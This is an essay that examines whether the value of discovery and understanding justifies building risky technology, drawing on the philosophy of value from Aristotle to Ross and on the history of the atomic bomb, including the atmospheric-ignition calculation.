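# Discovery and understanding as reasons to build powerful and risky technology

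## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

The discovery argument is that people should build a technology, despite its risks, because it would greatly advance knowledge. Physicists gave it as one reason for building the atomic bomb. It came up again in disputes over genetic engineering and particle colliders, and some people now building advanced AI make it too. It rests on a much older idea, held by Greek philosophers, that knowledge is worth having even when nobody can use it.

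In November 1945, the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer told the scientists of the Los Alamos bomb laboratory that a scientist believes it is "good to find out how the world works" and good to give mankind the greatest possible power over it (*Farewell, Los Alamos*, republished by the laboratory in 2023). But knowledge and power are different goods, and one may justify a risk that the other does not.

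### The argument, premise by premise

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Understanding how the world works has value for its own sake.
2. Advancing that understanding is a collective purpose, meaning an aim that belongs to humanity across generations and not only to the individuals who pursue it.
3. Building this technology would advance that understanding greatly.
4. The advance is worth the risk that comes with building.
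5. So people should build the technology.

Someone can accept the value of understanding, the shared purpose and the forecast of great advances, and still reject the conclusion because they think the gain isn't worth the risk. The forecast is also an ordinary prediction that could be wrong. For example, designers may learn very little from a machine that works exactly as they hoped.

The premise about a collective purpose helps explain why bystanders should share the risks of discovery. It would be odd to ask this of them if understanding were only a pleasure for researchers, but if humanity is pursuing it together, even a farmer who never reads a physics paper has some stake in it. *Unfinished Business* (Knutzen, 2023) develops the related thought that human extinction would be unfortunate because it would leave important business undone. This is a different complaint from the loss of all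 the happiness that future people might have had. A defender of the discovery argument could drop the collective purpose, but would then need another explanation for why the farmer should share the danger.

A project can be worth the risk compared with doing nothing and still be the wrong thing to build now, if a safer route leads to the same knowledge or if the same project would be much safer in ten years.

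### How strong a conclusion?

People who agree that discovery is a reason to build may disagree enormously about how strong a reason it is. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value*, Roger goes to the emergency room with a dislocated shoulder. The doctors fix it, but in the waiting room he catches meningitis from another patient's sneeze and ends up with brain damage. The mended shoulder still counts in favor of the visit, even though the brain damage outweighs it. Philosophers call such a consideration pro tanto, meaning that it has some weight but other considerations can outweigh it.

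The weakest version of the discovery argument shows only that discovery is one reason to build, which other reasons can outweigh. This is easy to accept, but it seldom changes the decision unless the other reasons are close to balanced.

A more ambitious version is that the value of discovery justifies a stated level of risk, such as a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster of a given size. This version needs the number, because the claim that discovery is worth "some risk" is only the weak version.

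The strongest version of the claim is that discovery overrides precaution, so builders may go ahead whatever the precautionary principle recommends. That principle is a family of rules that call for protective action before anyone has proved a serious harm likely. Defending the strongest version would require showing that discovery is so valuable that hardly any danger could outweigh it. The extreme case is what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls indefeasible value, which no contrary consideration can defeat. The article's illustration relies on an omniscient God who declares that feeding the hungry is maximally valuable, always and everywhere. It is hard to see what could make discovery indefeasibly valuable.

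Reasons can also fail without anything outweighing them. In another of the encyclopedia's cases, Sylvia has a physical exam every year and then becomes invulnerable to every illness a doctor could diagnose. Her exams do no harm, but she no longer has a medical reason to have them. Similarly, the value of an instrument that would reveal a great deal may be outweighed by the danger that it would kill a thousand people, whereas an instrument that would reveal nothing lacks that value even if it is safe. Critics of a risky project sometimes object that it is dangerous and sometimes that it won't produce the promised knowledge, and answering one objection doesn't answer the other.

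### Final value, and what has it

Something has instrumental value if it is valuable because of what it leads to, and final value if it is valuable for its own sake. Cash is the standard example of instrumental value, since it is good only for what it buys. Health is useful too, but most people would want to be healthy even if it led to nothing else. Knowledge seems to be valuable in both ways. A commuter learns the bus timetable to get to work, but someone who wants to know where her great-grandparents came from may have no use for the answer.

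Many writers say "intrinsic value" where they mean final value. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) explain that intrinsic value depends on a thing's internal properties, while a thing has final value if it is valuable as an end. The usual example is a dress that belonged to Princess Diana. People value it for its own sake and above an exact replica, although the two differ only in their history. Discovery may be similar. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, reports the philosopher Thomas Hurka's principle that the first proof of a theorem is the most valuable and that repetitions decline in value to nothing. Whether a proof is the first depends on what other people have done, so if Hurka is right, part of a discovery's final value depends on facts outside the discovery itself.

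The terms for what has this value also need defining. A person who sees rain through the window knows that it is raining. Knowledge is more than a belief that happens to be true, but it is hard to say why it is better. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates points out that a traveller with a lucky true belief about the road to Larissa arrives just as surely as one who knows the way. He answers that knowledge is more securely tied to the truth. A traveller who knows the way, for example, will keep going when the road seems to bend in the wrong direction.

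A discovery is the event of finding out something that was not known before. A gardener who lifts a stone and finds an ants' nest that nobody had noticed has made a small discovery, even if she has no idea why the ants settled there. Understanding is a grasp of how and why things are connected, and she would need it to know why the ants chose that spot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the example of someone who understands a coffee spill by connecting it with the knee that jostled the table. Feeling that one understands something does not guarantee that one does, since conspiracy theorists often have that feeling.

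These distinctions matter to the opening premise because it is doubtful that all knowledge has much final value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* describes a person who measures every grain of sand on a beach for no good reason. She learns many truths, but the activity still seems pointless. One reply is that each truth does have a little pro tanto final value, which the waste of her time outweighs. This reply preserves the principle that all knowledge has final value, but it doesn't help someone justify a serious risk, since a little value per truth would not outweigh much.

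Understanding is the better candidate. Grimm (2009) notes in *Understanding* that many philosophers of science consider it the good at which scientific inquiry aims, and think it involves more than collecting true beliefs. Jonathan Kvanvig and Duncan Pritchard have both argued that it is worth more than knowledge. Pritchard's reason, as Greco (2021) summarizes it in *The value of knowledge*, is that only understanding counts as a genuine intellectual achievement. Berit Brogaard objects that Kvanvig compares a rich kind of understanding with a thin kind of knowledge, and that knowing a whole subject, unlike knowing a single fact, also requires a grasp of how its parts fit together. This dispute damages the discovery argument less than it may seem to, because both sides value that grasp over isolated facts. But their agreement on this point means that a long list of new findings is not yet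 evidence of the good that the opening premise is about.

### A telescope and a vaccine

Suppose one team wants to build a telescope that would show how the first galaxies formed, and another wants to make a vaccine against a disease that kills ten thousand children a year. Both projects carry the same small chance of an explosion that would kill people living nearby.

The vaccine team can answer the neighbours by comparing the lives the vaccine could save with the lives the project puts at risk. That answer would hold even if nobody ever learned why the vaccine works. The telescope won't save lives, so its project is worth the risk only if seeing how galaxies formed is worth a small chance of killing someone, and the team has to be willing to say so.

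One easier argument for the telescope is that its light sensors will improve medical scanners. They may, and that belongs in the decision, but this argument is separate from the one about discovery, and different facts would defeat it. If a camera company could develop the same sensors with no danger of explosion, the medical case for the telescope would disappear, while the value of seeing the first galaxies would not change. If another observatory had already published the pictures, the telescope would lose the discovery case and keep the medical one.

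Real projects produce both understanding and practical benefits. Vaccine research teaches people about the immune system as well as saving lives, and telescopes have practical by-products. Both kinds of value should be counted, but separately. Someone who combines them into a single total for "knowledge" may end up using saved lives to justify a risk that wasn't needed to save them.

### Putting risk into the sum

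Expected value is the usual tool for such sums. It is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Give a successful telescope a value of 100, the explosion a value of −5,000 and doing nothing a value of 0, and suppose that the chance of an explosion is 1%:

0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × (−5,000) = 99 − 50 = 49

The result is above zero, so by this measure the team should build. At a 2% chance of explosion the total is 98 − 100 = −2, so the team should not build. The break-even point is just under 2%. Anyone who defends "some stated level of risk" has to give a figure like this.

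I chose 100 and −5,000 without measuring anything, and the telescope team couldn't measure these values either, because there is no unit for the final value of understanding galaxies. Yet the ratio between the two numbers determines the answer. The method also treats a gamble and a sure thing with the same average as equally good. Mogensen calls this attitude risk neutral and argues that orthodox decision theory supports it less than one might expect where moral value is concerned. A risk-averse team would set its limit somewhere below 2%.

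For some technologies, the worst outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) explains that extinction alone is too narrow a definition, because other outcomes could be about as bad. A nuclear war might leave a few survivors in permanent poverty, or an oppressive regime might take control of the whole world for good. *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2012) also includes permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never develops the technology it was capable of. Both advocates of building and their critics can therefore appeal to the concept, since a permanent ban might count as an existential catastrophe.

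How bad extinction would be depends on who and what counts. The person-affecting view counts only benefits and harms to people who exist or will exist anyway. The impersonal view also counts the value of lives and achievements that may never come about. The philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He believed most people see the bigger difference between peace and the 99% war. He made the impersonal judgement that the difference between the two wars is very much greater, because a war that killed everyone would also wipe out all the history still to come. Owen Clifton repeats an objection to the impersonal view in an abstract on the Queen's University website: "we have reason to make people happy, not to make happy people".

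The discovery argument is hard to reconcile with a strict person-affecting view, which treats an unmade discovery as a loss only if some actual person is worse off without it. It fits better with perfectionism, which Mogensen describes as the view that excellence in pursuits such as science and the arts is good in itself, apart from anyone's well-being. But anyone who counts possible future achievements as a reason to build a risky technology must also count the risk of extinction against it, because extinction would end all later discovery.

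### Knowing, building and building now

It is easy to confuse three questions: whether to know something, whether to build what makes it knowable, and whether to do so now. For example, a haulier may reasonably want to know whether an old bridge can carry a forty-tonne lorry. Driving the lorry across would answer the question, but an engineer with the original drawings might be able to answer it too. If driving across is the only way to find out, the haulier can still wait until the police have cleared the footpath underneath.

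The final value of understanding bears most directly on whether we should know something. Some people think humanity would be better off never learning some things, such as how to make a virus more contagious. But most objections to risky technology are to building it. Someone who opposes the telescope because of the explosion may be as curious about galaxies as the astronomers are, and would be delighted if a computer model or an existing instrument could give the same understanding.

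The question of timing needs its own argument, because someone can consistently prefer launching a technology to never launching it and still prefer a delay. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers the case of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. He first compares launching it immediately with never launching it, then asks how long it would be worth waiting while safety research reduces the risk.

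Bostrom's main reason for hurry is that people now alive will die in the meantime. Understanding for its own sake is a much weaker reason to hurry, because whatever is true about the first galaxies will still be true in fifty years. Waiting still does some harm, since some people who would have loved to know will have died by then, and a delay can become permanent. But half a million children would die if the vaccine were delayed by fifty years, and the telescope team can't point to any comparable harm when the neighbours ask it to wait.

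## From Aristotle to Ross: why knowledge was held to be good in itself

In the *Metaphysics*, written in the fourth century BC, Aristotle defended understanding as valuable for its own sake. He started from the claim that all people naturally desire to know. His first evidence was that people take pleasure in their senses, and like looking at things even when they don't plan to act on what they see.

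The desire he has in mind is to understand causes, not to collect every sort of fact. A doctor with long experience may know that a remedy helped Callias when he had a fever, and Socrates too, while someone with the theory knows that it helps everyone of a certain constitution, and why. Aristotle admits that doctors with only experience often cure more patients than those with only theory, since the patient is always a particular person. Yet people think the one who knows the cause is wiser, so they must admire knowledge for something besides its results. *The Desire to Know*, a chapter on the opening of the *Metaphysics*, traces this progression from perception through memory and experience to wisdom, the knowledge of first causes.

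Aristotle also argues from history. He says that people began to philosophize because things puzzled them, and only once they had nearly everything they needed for life and comfort, so they can't have been looking for something useful. He also says that mathematics began in Egypt because the priests there had leisure. This history is doubtful, since Herodotus had already traced Egyptian geometry to the practical need to measure fields after the Nile flooded.

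Aristotle's better example of satisfied curiosity comes from geometry. No unit of length, however small, fits a whole number of times into both the side and the diagonal of a square. People are amazed when they first hear this, but a geometer who knows why it is true would be amazed if it were false. The geometer has gained understanding, even if nothing else.

### A good that needs no machines

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, under the heading *Whether Pleasure or Contemplation is the Highest Good*, Aristotle argues that the best life is one of contemplation, meaning the active exercise of understanding. He says people can keep it up longer than any other activity and need little equipment for it. It also seems to be the only activity people love for its own sake, because it produces nothing beyond itself. He contrasts it with war, which he says only a murderer would start for its own sake.

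Aristotle's ideal of contemplation requires no new technology, only the necessities of life, some free time and perhaps a few companions to think with. He also puts little weight on discovery, since he expects people who have attained knowledge to pass their time more pleasantly than people who are still looking for it. Anyone who uses his claim that understanding is good in itself to justify building a dangerous instrument must also argue that the understanding already within reach is not enough. The good he describes also belongs to the thinker's own life, so it gives a farmer who never contemplates anything no obvious reason to share the risks.

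The step from desire to value is also open to challenge. Bergström (1994), in *Notes on the Value of Science*, points out that some people want money or fame for its own sake, and we don't conclude that money and fame are good in themselves. He also doubts the desire itself, because he thinks a scientist typically wants to be the one who finds the answer, not merely for somebody to find it. Aristotle has a separate argument that doesn't rest on desire. He holds that understanding is what a human being most truly is, so a life spent using it is the best human life. But this argument works only for readers who accept that a creature's nature determines what is good for it.

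### Bacon and the power to produce effects

Francis Bacon, an English lawyer and statesman, thought the Greek tradition had produced far too little. In the preface to *The Great Instauration* (1620; *The Works of Francis Bacon*, vol. 4), he compares Greek wisdom to a boy who can talk but can't father children. He says people should seek knowledge "for the benefit and use of life", and he lists pleasure of the mind among the inferior motives.

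Bacon held that human knowledge and human power meet, because someone who doesn't know the cause can't produce the effect. A potter who learns that a certain heat hardens clay can use that fact to make bricks.

Bacon complained that experimenters chased practical results, or "fruit", too early when they should have looked for "light", and reminded them that God made only light on the first day. Still, he wanted light first mainly because better fruit would follow. He also expected one generation to hand the work on to the next, and in a passage that Bergström quotes, he ranks three kinds of ambition. The lowest is to extend one's own power within one's country, the next is to extend the country's power over other people, and the noblest is to extend the power of the human race over the universe. So Bacon already has a collective purpose, but power is a large part of it.

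If knowing causes gives people the power to produce effects, some knowledge will give them the power to produce terrible ones. Bacon took this up in *New Atlantis*, an unfinished story that the Francis Bacon Research Trust republished in 2026. European sailors reach a Pacific island with a great research college called Salomon's House. The college aims to learn the causes of things and to enlarge human empire "to the effecting of all things possible". Its fellows breed new animals, test poisons on beasts, build weapons more violent than Europe's greatest cannon and mix fires that burn in water. They meet to decide which inventions and findings to publish, and they all swear to conceal the rest. They reveal some of these secrets to the state but not others.

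This arrangement is surprisingly cautious for such an ambitious college, but it limits only publication, not research. Three of the fellows try whatever new experiments they think good. The official who describes the college gives no rule for choosing what to hide, and he mentions no outsiders at the meetings. An oath of secrecy also protects people only from misuse, not from accidents such as one of the unquenchable fires spreading to the neighbours during a trial.

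### Rousseau's complaint and Kant's answer

Bacon trusted charity to govern the use of knowledge, but Jean-Jacques Rousseau thought that pursuing knowledge ruins the character needed to use it well. His first *Discourse* (1750) won a prize from the Academy of Dijon, which had asked whether the revival of the sciences and arts had improved morals. Rousseau answered that minds had grown more corrupt as learning advanced. Bergström reports that he accused the sciences of breeding idleness and destroying what people hold sacred, and that he praised Sparta for its happy ignorance. He also argued that because truth has only one form and falsehood has endless forms, inquirers must pass through many errors, which do more harm than the truth does good. He compared nature keeping knowledge from people to a mother snatching a dangerous weapon from her child.

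Rousseau's historical argument is weak. He lists learned states that decayed, such as Egypt, Athens and Rome, but he doesn't ask how many ignorant ones decayed too, or whether wealth was to blame. He also makes exceptions for geniuses such as Bacon. But his charge would still apply even if no experiment ever hurt a bystander, because the damage he describes is to the people who learn and to those who admire them.

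A more modern complaint is about weapons and other practical effects. In a 1981 passage that Bergström quotes, the philosopher Michael Dummett wrote that people would be far better off on balance if all scientific research had stopped for good in 1900 or 1920. Stopping then would have meant no penicillin. Bergström doesn't endorse the claim, but he thinks we should take such pessimism seriously.

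In *Idea for a Universal History with a Cosmopolitan Aim* (1784), Immanuel Kant allows that Rousseau was not far wrong to prefer the life of savages, if one leaves out the last stage that humanity has yet to reach, but he thinks Rousseau judged too early. He begins his argument for expecting that stage by assuming that a creature's natural capacities are there to develop fully at some time. Reason needs trial, practice and teaching because it doesn't work by instinct, and a single person would have to live enormously long to learn to use it fully. Human lives are short, so reason can develop completely only in the species, over many generations that each pass on what they have learned.

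This is an early form of the claim that understanding is a collective purpose. Kant was troubled that earlier generations seem to labour for the sake of later ones, and that only the last will live in the house all the others built.

Kant's argument gives only limited support to building risky technology. His goal was for humanity to develop all its capacities under a just constitution and a peaceful league of states, and science was only one part of that. He also assumed that individuals die but the species is immortal. Once people can destroy the species, a purpose that only the species can complete gives them a strong reason to keep it alive and hardly any reason to risk it to finish sooner. The argument also depends on nature having aims. Someone who thinks that natural selection produced human reason without any aim needs another reason to say that humanity ought to complete anything.

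Kant's other famous essay of 1784, *What Is Enlightenment?*, gives critics of precaution a more useful argument. Kant says it would be a crime against human nature for one age to prevent the next from extending its knowledge or correcting its errors. He was writing about church doctrine, but the same reasoning counts against a permanent ban on a field of research. It counts much less against a delay, which leaves the next generation free to choose.

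### Three ways of subtracting everything else

Later philosophers tried to determine whether knowledge is good in itself without relying on nature's aims or on what people happen to want. They set aside everything else that is good about knowledge and asked whether any value remained.

In *The Methods of Ethics*, first published in 1874, Henry Sidgwick considers whether knowledge is good in itself. Suppose two people both feel the thrill of having understood something, but only one of them is right. Sidgwick distinguishes the conscious experience, which they share, from the relation between the mind and the world, which only one of them has. He accepts that a person may prefer a painful truth to a comfortable fiction. But when he considers that relation apart from any experience that accompanies or results from it, he finds nothing desirable in it. He thinks that, on calm reflection, people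 can justify the importance they give to knowledge only by its contribution to happiness.

Sidgwick supports this with a claim about ordinary opinion. He says people honour science roughly in proportion to its usefulness, if usefulness includes the innocent pleasure of curiosity and the chance that a seemingly useless result will become useful later. When people seriously dispute whether a branch of research is legitimate, both sides argue about its benefits. His example was the Victorian controversy over vivisection, the cutting open of living animals for research. If he is right, people say they value knowledge for itself, but they defend research by its benefits once somebody objects to the harm it does. That would be a problem for the discovery argument, although people in a public dispute naturally give the reasons they expect their opponents to accept, and they may have others.

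In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore, a former student of Sidgwick's, proposed a more general test of whether something has value in itself, which is whether its existence would still be good if it existed absolutely alone. To argue against Sidgwick, he imagined two worlds that nobody would ever see, one full of beauty and the other a single heap of filth. Moore thought it better that the beautiful world exist. If he was right, happiness can't be the only good.

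But Moore concluded from his test that knowledge has little or no value by itself, though it adds enormously to the value of larger wholes, above all the love of other people and the enjoyment of beauty. He thought loving a real friend was much better than loving an imaginary one, even if the two felt the same. He explained this with his principle of organic unities, which holds that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. Salt, for example, is unpleasant by the spoonful but improves a soup. On this view, the imaginary telescope team could claim great value if someone admired the first galaxies and rightly believed they were real, but very little for a correct catalogue that gave nobody any joy.

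In *The Right and the Good* (1930), W. D. Ross gives the strongest argument that knowledge is good in itself. He asks the reader to compare two states of the universe with equal virtue and equal pleasure, where pleasure goes to virtuous people to the same extent. They differ only in that people in one have a far greater understanding of the nature and laws of the universe. Ross thought nobody could doubt that this state is better.

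This comparison is easier to make than Moore's, because the reader doesn't have to imagine knowledge existing entirely by itself. It also answers the suspicion that we like knowledge only for the happiness it brings, since the two worlds are equally happy.

A doubter can reply that readers may prefer the better-informed world out of habit, whatever the thought experiment stipulates. Bergström suggests that curiosity may have helped our ancestors survive, and that people who often want something as a means easily come to want it for its own sake. Either could explain this preference even if knowledge has no final value. He adds that most defenders of the doctrine are scientists and intellectuals, who benefit when others believe it. Ross should therefore be less sure that nobody could disagree. But evolution presumably also explains why people want pleasure and dislike pain, and Bergström goes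 on to judge science by its effects on the welfare of sentient beings. If an evolutionary origin counts against valuing knowledge for its own sake, he needs to explain why it doesn't also count against valuing welfare.

### The number of grains on a beach

Even readers who agree with Ross may doubt that every truth is worth knowing. The usual example is a person measuring sand on a beach, but Bergström takes his examples from real scholarship. He says most people don't care at all about new findings on the adverbs in Shakespeare's plays or the causes of Yugoslav inflation in the early 1970s.

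Ross recognizes this problem and considers someone who knows how many storeys a building has but nothing about how this relates to other facts. He admits that such knowledge might seem worthless, but decides on reflection that it is still better to be right than wrong. He ranks it far below what he calls insight or understanding, which is knowledge of general principles and of how facts depend on them.

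Nick Treanor gives a different reply in *Trivial Truths and the Aim of Inquiry* (2014). The objection assumes that someone who counts ten thousand grains learns a great deal, because she could write down ten thousand true sentences. Treanor argues that counting sentences is a bad way to measure how much a person knows. If she learned very little, the fact that her counting was pointless is no evidence that truth lacks value.

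With either reply, the defender must still say what makes some truths matter more than others. One answer is how much they explain. Newton's law of gravitation explains tides, falling apples and the orbits of planets, whereas the number of grains in a handful of sand explains almost nothing. This answer fits Ross's comparison, which concerns the laws of the universe, and Aristotle's preference for causes. But Philip Kitcher argues in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) that which truths are significant depends partly on the practical interests and curiosity of particular people at particular times. If so, researchers can't decide by themselves how much a discovery matters and then present the answer to the people who will bear the risk.

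Valuing understanding also raises the question of who understands. Bergström argues that as science advances, each person knows a smaller share of what there is to know. He cites a count of 33,000 scientific periodicals in 1934 and reports that in his informal survey, all the professors agreed that about three-quarters of the research in their own field was bad or uninteresting. Papers that nobody reads with understanding would not make the world better in the way Ross describes.

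### How much is it worth?

Suppose that Ross is right about the two worlds. For simplicity, suppose also that the value of a world is a plain sum:

value = happiness + virtue + *w* × understanding

Here *w* is the weight of a unit of understanding. Because Ross keeps happiness and virtue equal across the worlds he compares, his comparison shows only that *w* is greater than zero. Anyone who gives understanding a positive weight, however small or large, will choose the same world.

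People who weigh understanding differently against happiness will disagree about how much risk a dangerous experiment can justify. Suppose an experiment adds 10 units of understanding if it succeeds and destroys 10,000 units of happiness if it fails, and one unit of understanding is worth *w* units of happiness. If *w* is 1, the expected value breaks even when the chance of disaster is about one in a thousand. If *w* is 0.01, the limit is about one in a hundred thousand, and if *w* is 100, it is one in eleven. Ross's comparison does not determine which of these limits to use. If Moore is right about organic unities, the value of understanding may also depend on what else is in the world, in which case no single value of *w* would be correct.

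A comparison can show how much weight knowledge has only if it trades knowledge against something else. Bergström describes such a case, although he uses it for another purpose. Ivan is dying and can do nothing but watch television. One channel shows films he would greatly enjoy, and the other shows educational programmes that would give him less pleasure and much more knowledge. It seems absurd to say that he ought to watch the educational ones, and Bergström concludes that knowledge has no intrinsic value. This doesn't follow, because knowledge could have some final value and still be worth less than the pleasure Ivan would give up. But the case does count against giving a few weeks of learning a very high weight, and defenders of risky research must give knowledge a high weight if they want to weigh it against lives.

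Ross ranks virtue highest, then knowledge, then pleasure, but he never says how much of one would outweigh a given amount of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* relates John Rawls's complaint that a theory with several principles and no account of how to weigh them is only "half a conception". Ross's example of a promise has the same gap. He says that a person shouldn't break a promise that would bring one man 100 units of good to give another man 101, and that only a much greater difference would justify breaking it, but he doesn't say how much greater.

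Ross's wider theory also limits the risks that the pursuit of knowledge can justify. He held that people have a duty to promote four goods, which are knowledge, pleasure, virtue and justice, and a separate duty not to harm others. The encyclopedia quotes his view that people have a claim not to serve as mere means to others' pleasure, and that one should respect this claim unless the gain to the community is "very considerable". A builder who appeals to Ross therefore has to show more than a positive expected value. The expected understanding would have to be great enough to override the claims of the people in danger. Ross also held that no increase in knowledge is worth a deliberate failure to do one's duty.

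## The atomic bomb, 1939 to 1954: discovery as a reason to build

Ross never said how much danger a gain in knowledge could justify. Fifteen years after his book appeared, physicists working for the American government built the atomic bomb. Oppenheimer, who directed its design at Los Alamos, gave the value of knowledge as one of the reasons for building it.

The discovery that led to the atomic bomb did not require building one. In December 1938, the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found in a Berlin laboratory that neutrons could split uranium atoms. Physicists soon realized that each split might release more neutrons, which could split more atoms in a chain reaction. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter drafted by the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, telling President Roosevelt that this might make an extremely powerful bomb possible. *The Cosmos in Your Pocket* (2007)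 points out that no laboratory experiment had yet shown that such reactions would run at the temperatures and densities of an explosion. The nearest thing to evidence was that the same physics explained why stars shine.

By 1942 the theorists were much surer. According to *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021), a group that met at Berkeley considered the atomic bomb a "settled issue" after two days, although they expected building one to take a great scientific and technical effort. Edward Teller, a member of the group, then had time to distract the others with his idea for a far larger weapon, the hydrogen bomb.

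### Finding out and handing over power

In his farewell speech at Los Alamos on 2 November 1945, Oppenheimer listed the reasons people had given for joining the project. They had feared that the enemy would get the bomb first, and early on they had thought the war might be impossible to win without it. Some were curious or wanted adventure. Others argued that since the weapon was possible in principle, the world ought to learn what it could do and deal with it. Some thought the United States was the country least likely to let the development end in disaster. Oppenheimer thought all of this was true and that he had said it all himself at one time or another.

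But he went on to say that the real reason for building the bomb was "an organic necessity", because a scientist cannot stop such a thing. This is a claim about what scientists are like, and it doesn't justify building the bomb. Even if scientists can't stop themselves, that is no reason to let them put other people at risk.

Oppenheimer's justification was that it is good to find things out and good to give mankind at large power to use according to its own values. He thought every scientist believes both claims, and he combined them in a single sentence. Two weeks later he combined them again in an address to the American Philosophical Society, published as *Atomic Weapons* (Oppenheimer, 1946), where he called knowledge a good in itself and immediately mentioned the power that must come with it.

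Finding something out may be good even when nobody can use the result, as Ross thought, but handing over power is good only if the people who receive it will use it well enough. Judging that requires a forecast about governments and armies. The bomb also went to one government, not to mankind at large, and in the farewell speech Oppenheimer objected to President Truman's insistence on sole American responsibility for it. He pointed out that there were 140 million Americans in a world of two billion people. He proposed that countries set up a joint commission for atomic energy and that nobody make any bombs.

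Oppenheimer's account of what the builders learned weakens the discovery argument. He told the Los Alamos scientists that their work had involved no revolutionary ideas and that he didn't feel any of them had learned very much from it "in a deep sense". In the later address he said that it had produced little fundamental discovery and no great new insight into the physical world. But he added that there had been many surprises, and that physicists had learned a good many things about atomic nuclei and even more about how matter behaves under extreme conditions. The results were going into a fifteen-volume handbook, but he said it would be too dangerous to tell his audience about them.

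On Oppenheimer's account, the premise that building the bomb would greatly advance understanding was false. The great advance was the discovery of fission, which came first. Building the bomb added useful but ordinary physics, and secrecy kept much of it from other scientists. So however valuable understanding may be for its own sake, that value gave hardly any reason to build the bomb. The war and the power the bomb would bring were still possible reasons, but they belong to other arguments.

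A defender could answer that the project gave physics new instruments. Oppenheimer mentioned nuclear reactors, which produced enough neutrons for physicists to use in research. This is a good argument for building reactors, but a country could have built them without building a bomb. Oppenheimer warned, however, that the two technologies were close, and that any working reactor could supply material for weapons.

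He did not think the value of knowledge excused everything. In the address he called the bomb an evil thing by all the standards of the world he had grown up in, but he also gave "an unalterable yes" to the question of whether it is good to learn about the world. The two views are consistent if the good of learning is only a pro tanto reason, one that other reasons can outweigh.

### Would the first test burn the atmosphere?

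Before the first test, physicists on the project considered whether a bomb might ignite the atmosphere, which is mostly nitrogen. If an explosion made the air hot enough, nitrogen nuclei would fuse and release energy. That energy would heat the surrounding air, and the reaction might spread through the whole atmosphere. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a 1946 report, LA-602, a year after the test.

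They compared the energy that the reactions would put into the hot air with the energy that the air would lose. The main loss comes from fast electrons, which give off radiation that escapes because air is transparent to it. The three physicists divided one by the other:

safety factor = energy lost ÷ energy gained

If the factor is above 1, the fire goes out. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another at such energies, so the calculation was based on the most dangerous assumption wherever there was doubt: that nuclei react whenever they touch, and that every reaction releases as much energy as the most productive of the likely ones.

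Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the physicists' conclusion that no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions was "likely to be started". The physicists were disquieted that the safety factor fell as the air got hotter, to only about 1.6 at temperatures above a hundred billion degrees. But no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to that temperature. The hot region would need a radius of about 57 metres to retain the energy from its own reactions, and heating it would take the complete fission of more than a thousand tonnes of material. The test device contained about six kilograms of plutonium. In a ball of hot air that large, the radiation would also collide with electrons on its way out and carry off still more energy.

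Konopinski and his colleagues allowed for a remote chance that some more complicated kind of burning could keep itself going. In their last sentence they wrote that further work was highly desirable, because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

The test, code-named Trinity, took place in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021) reports that a few hours earlier the physicist Enrico Fermi jokingly took bets on whether a successful explosion would destroy the world. General Leslie Groves, the head of the project, was annoyed, but later decided that the talk had calmed people's nerves. People now compare the release of powerful AI systems to this test.

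A bridge with a safety factor of 1.6 can safely carry 1.6 times its heaviest load if the engineer's assumptions are right, but the factor doesn't measure the probability that those assumptions are wrong. Arthur Compton, who had led the project's laboratory in Chicago, reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of catastrophe had proved greater than three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent (2004), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds it hard to see how any meaningful calculation could have produced that figure. Konopinski and his colleagues neither estimated the probability of catastrophe nor gave a result from which someone could derive it.

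Compton's limit is still informative because, as Kent notes, he presumably believed that a risk of about this size was on the border of what was acceptable. In a world of two billion people, a three-in-a-million chance of killing everyone means 6,000 expected deaths, not counting later generations. Compton weighed this danger against losing the war, not against anything physicists might learn. He thought even losing was better than a real chance of ending mankind, and Inside Science quotes him as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis". Germany had surrendered more than two months before the test.

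Nine years later, weapons scientists did leave an important reaction out of a calculation. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which Los Alamos scientists predicted an explosion of 5 megatons and got 15. Their model had ignored the lithium-7 in the bomb's fuel, which reacted in ways they hadn't expected. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. Konopinski and his colleagues had looked for omissions of this kind, and had even considered the hydrogen in steam above a heated ocean. But exaggerating the danger of the reactions they considered could not protect against any they had missed.

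### People who stopped, and people who asked for restraint

Oppenheimer testified at a 1954 hearing that he didn't think anybody had opposed making the atomic bomb (*In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, ed. Polenberg, 2002). At least one physicist had left Los Alamos over it, though. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born member of the British team, had joined because he feared a German bomb, and he went home when he learned late in 1944 that Germany had given up trying to build one. In a 1985 essay, he recalled asking other scientists why they had stayed. The most common answer was scientific curiosity. Those who gave it wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test.

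If Rotblat remembered correctly, curiosity helped keep people at work. But they were curious whether a device would perform as they had predicted, and a correct prediction adds little understanding. The German surrender didn't slow the project. Oppenheimer testified that he could think of no time when they had worked harder to speed things up than between that surrender and the bombing of Japan. He explained that they wanted a bomb ready before the war ended, in case the country needed it. Because that reason is military, the faster pace is weak evidence for his "organic necessity".

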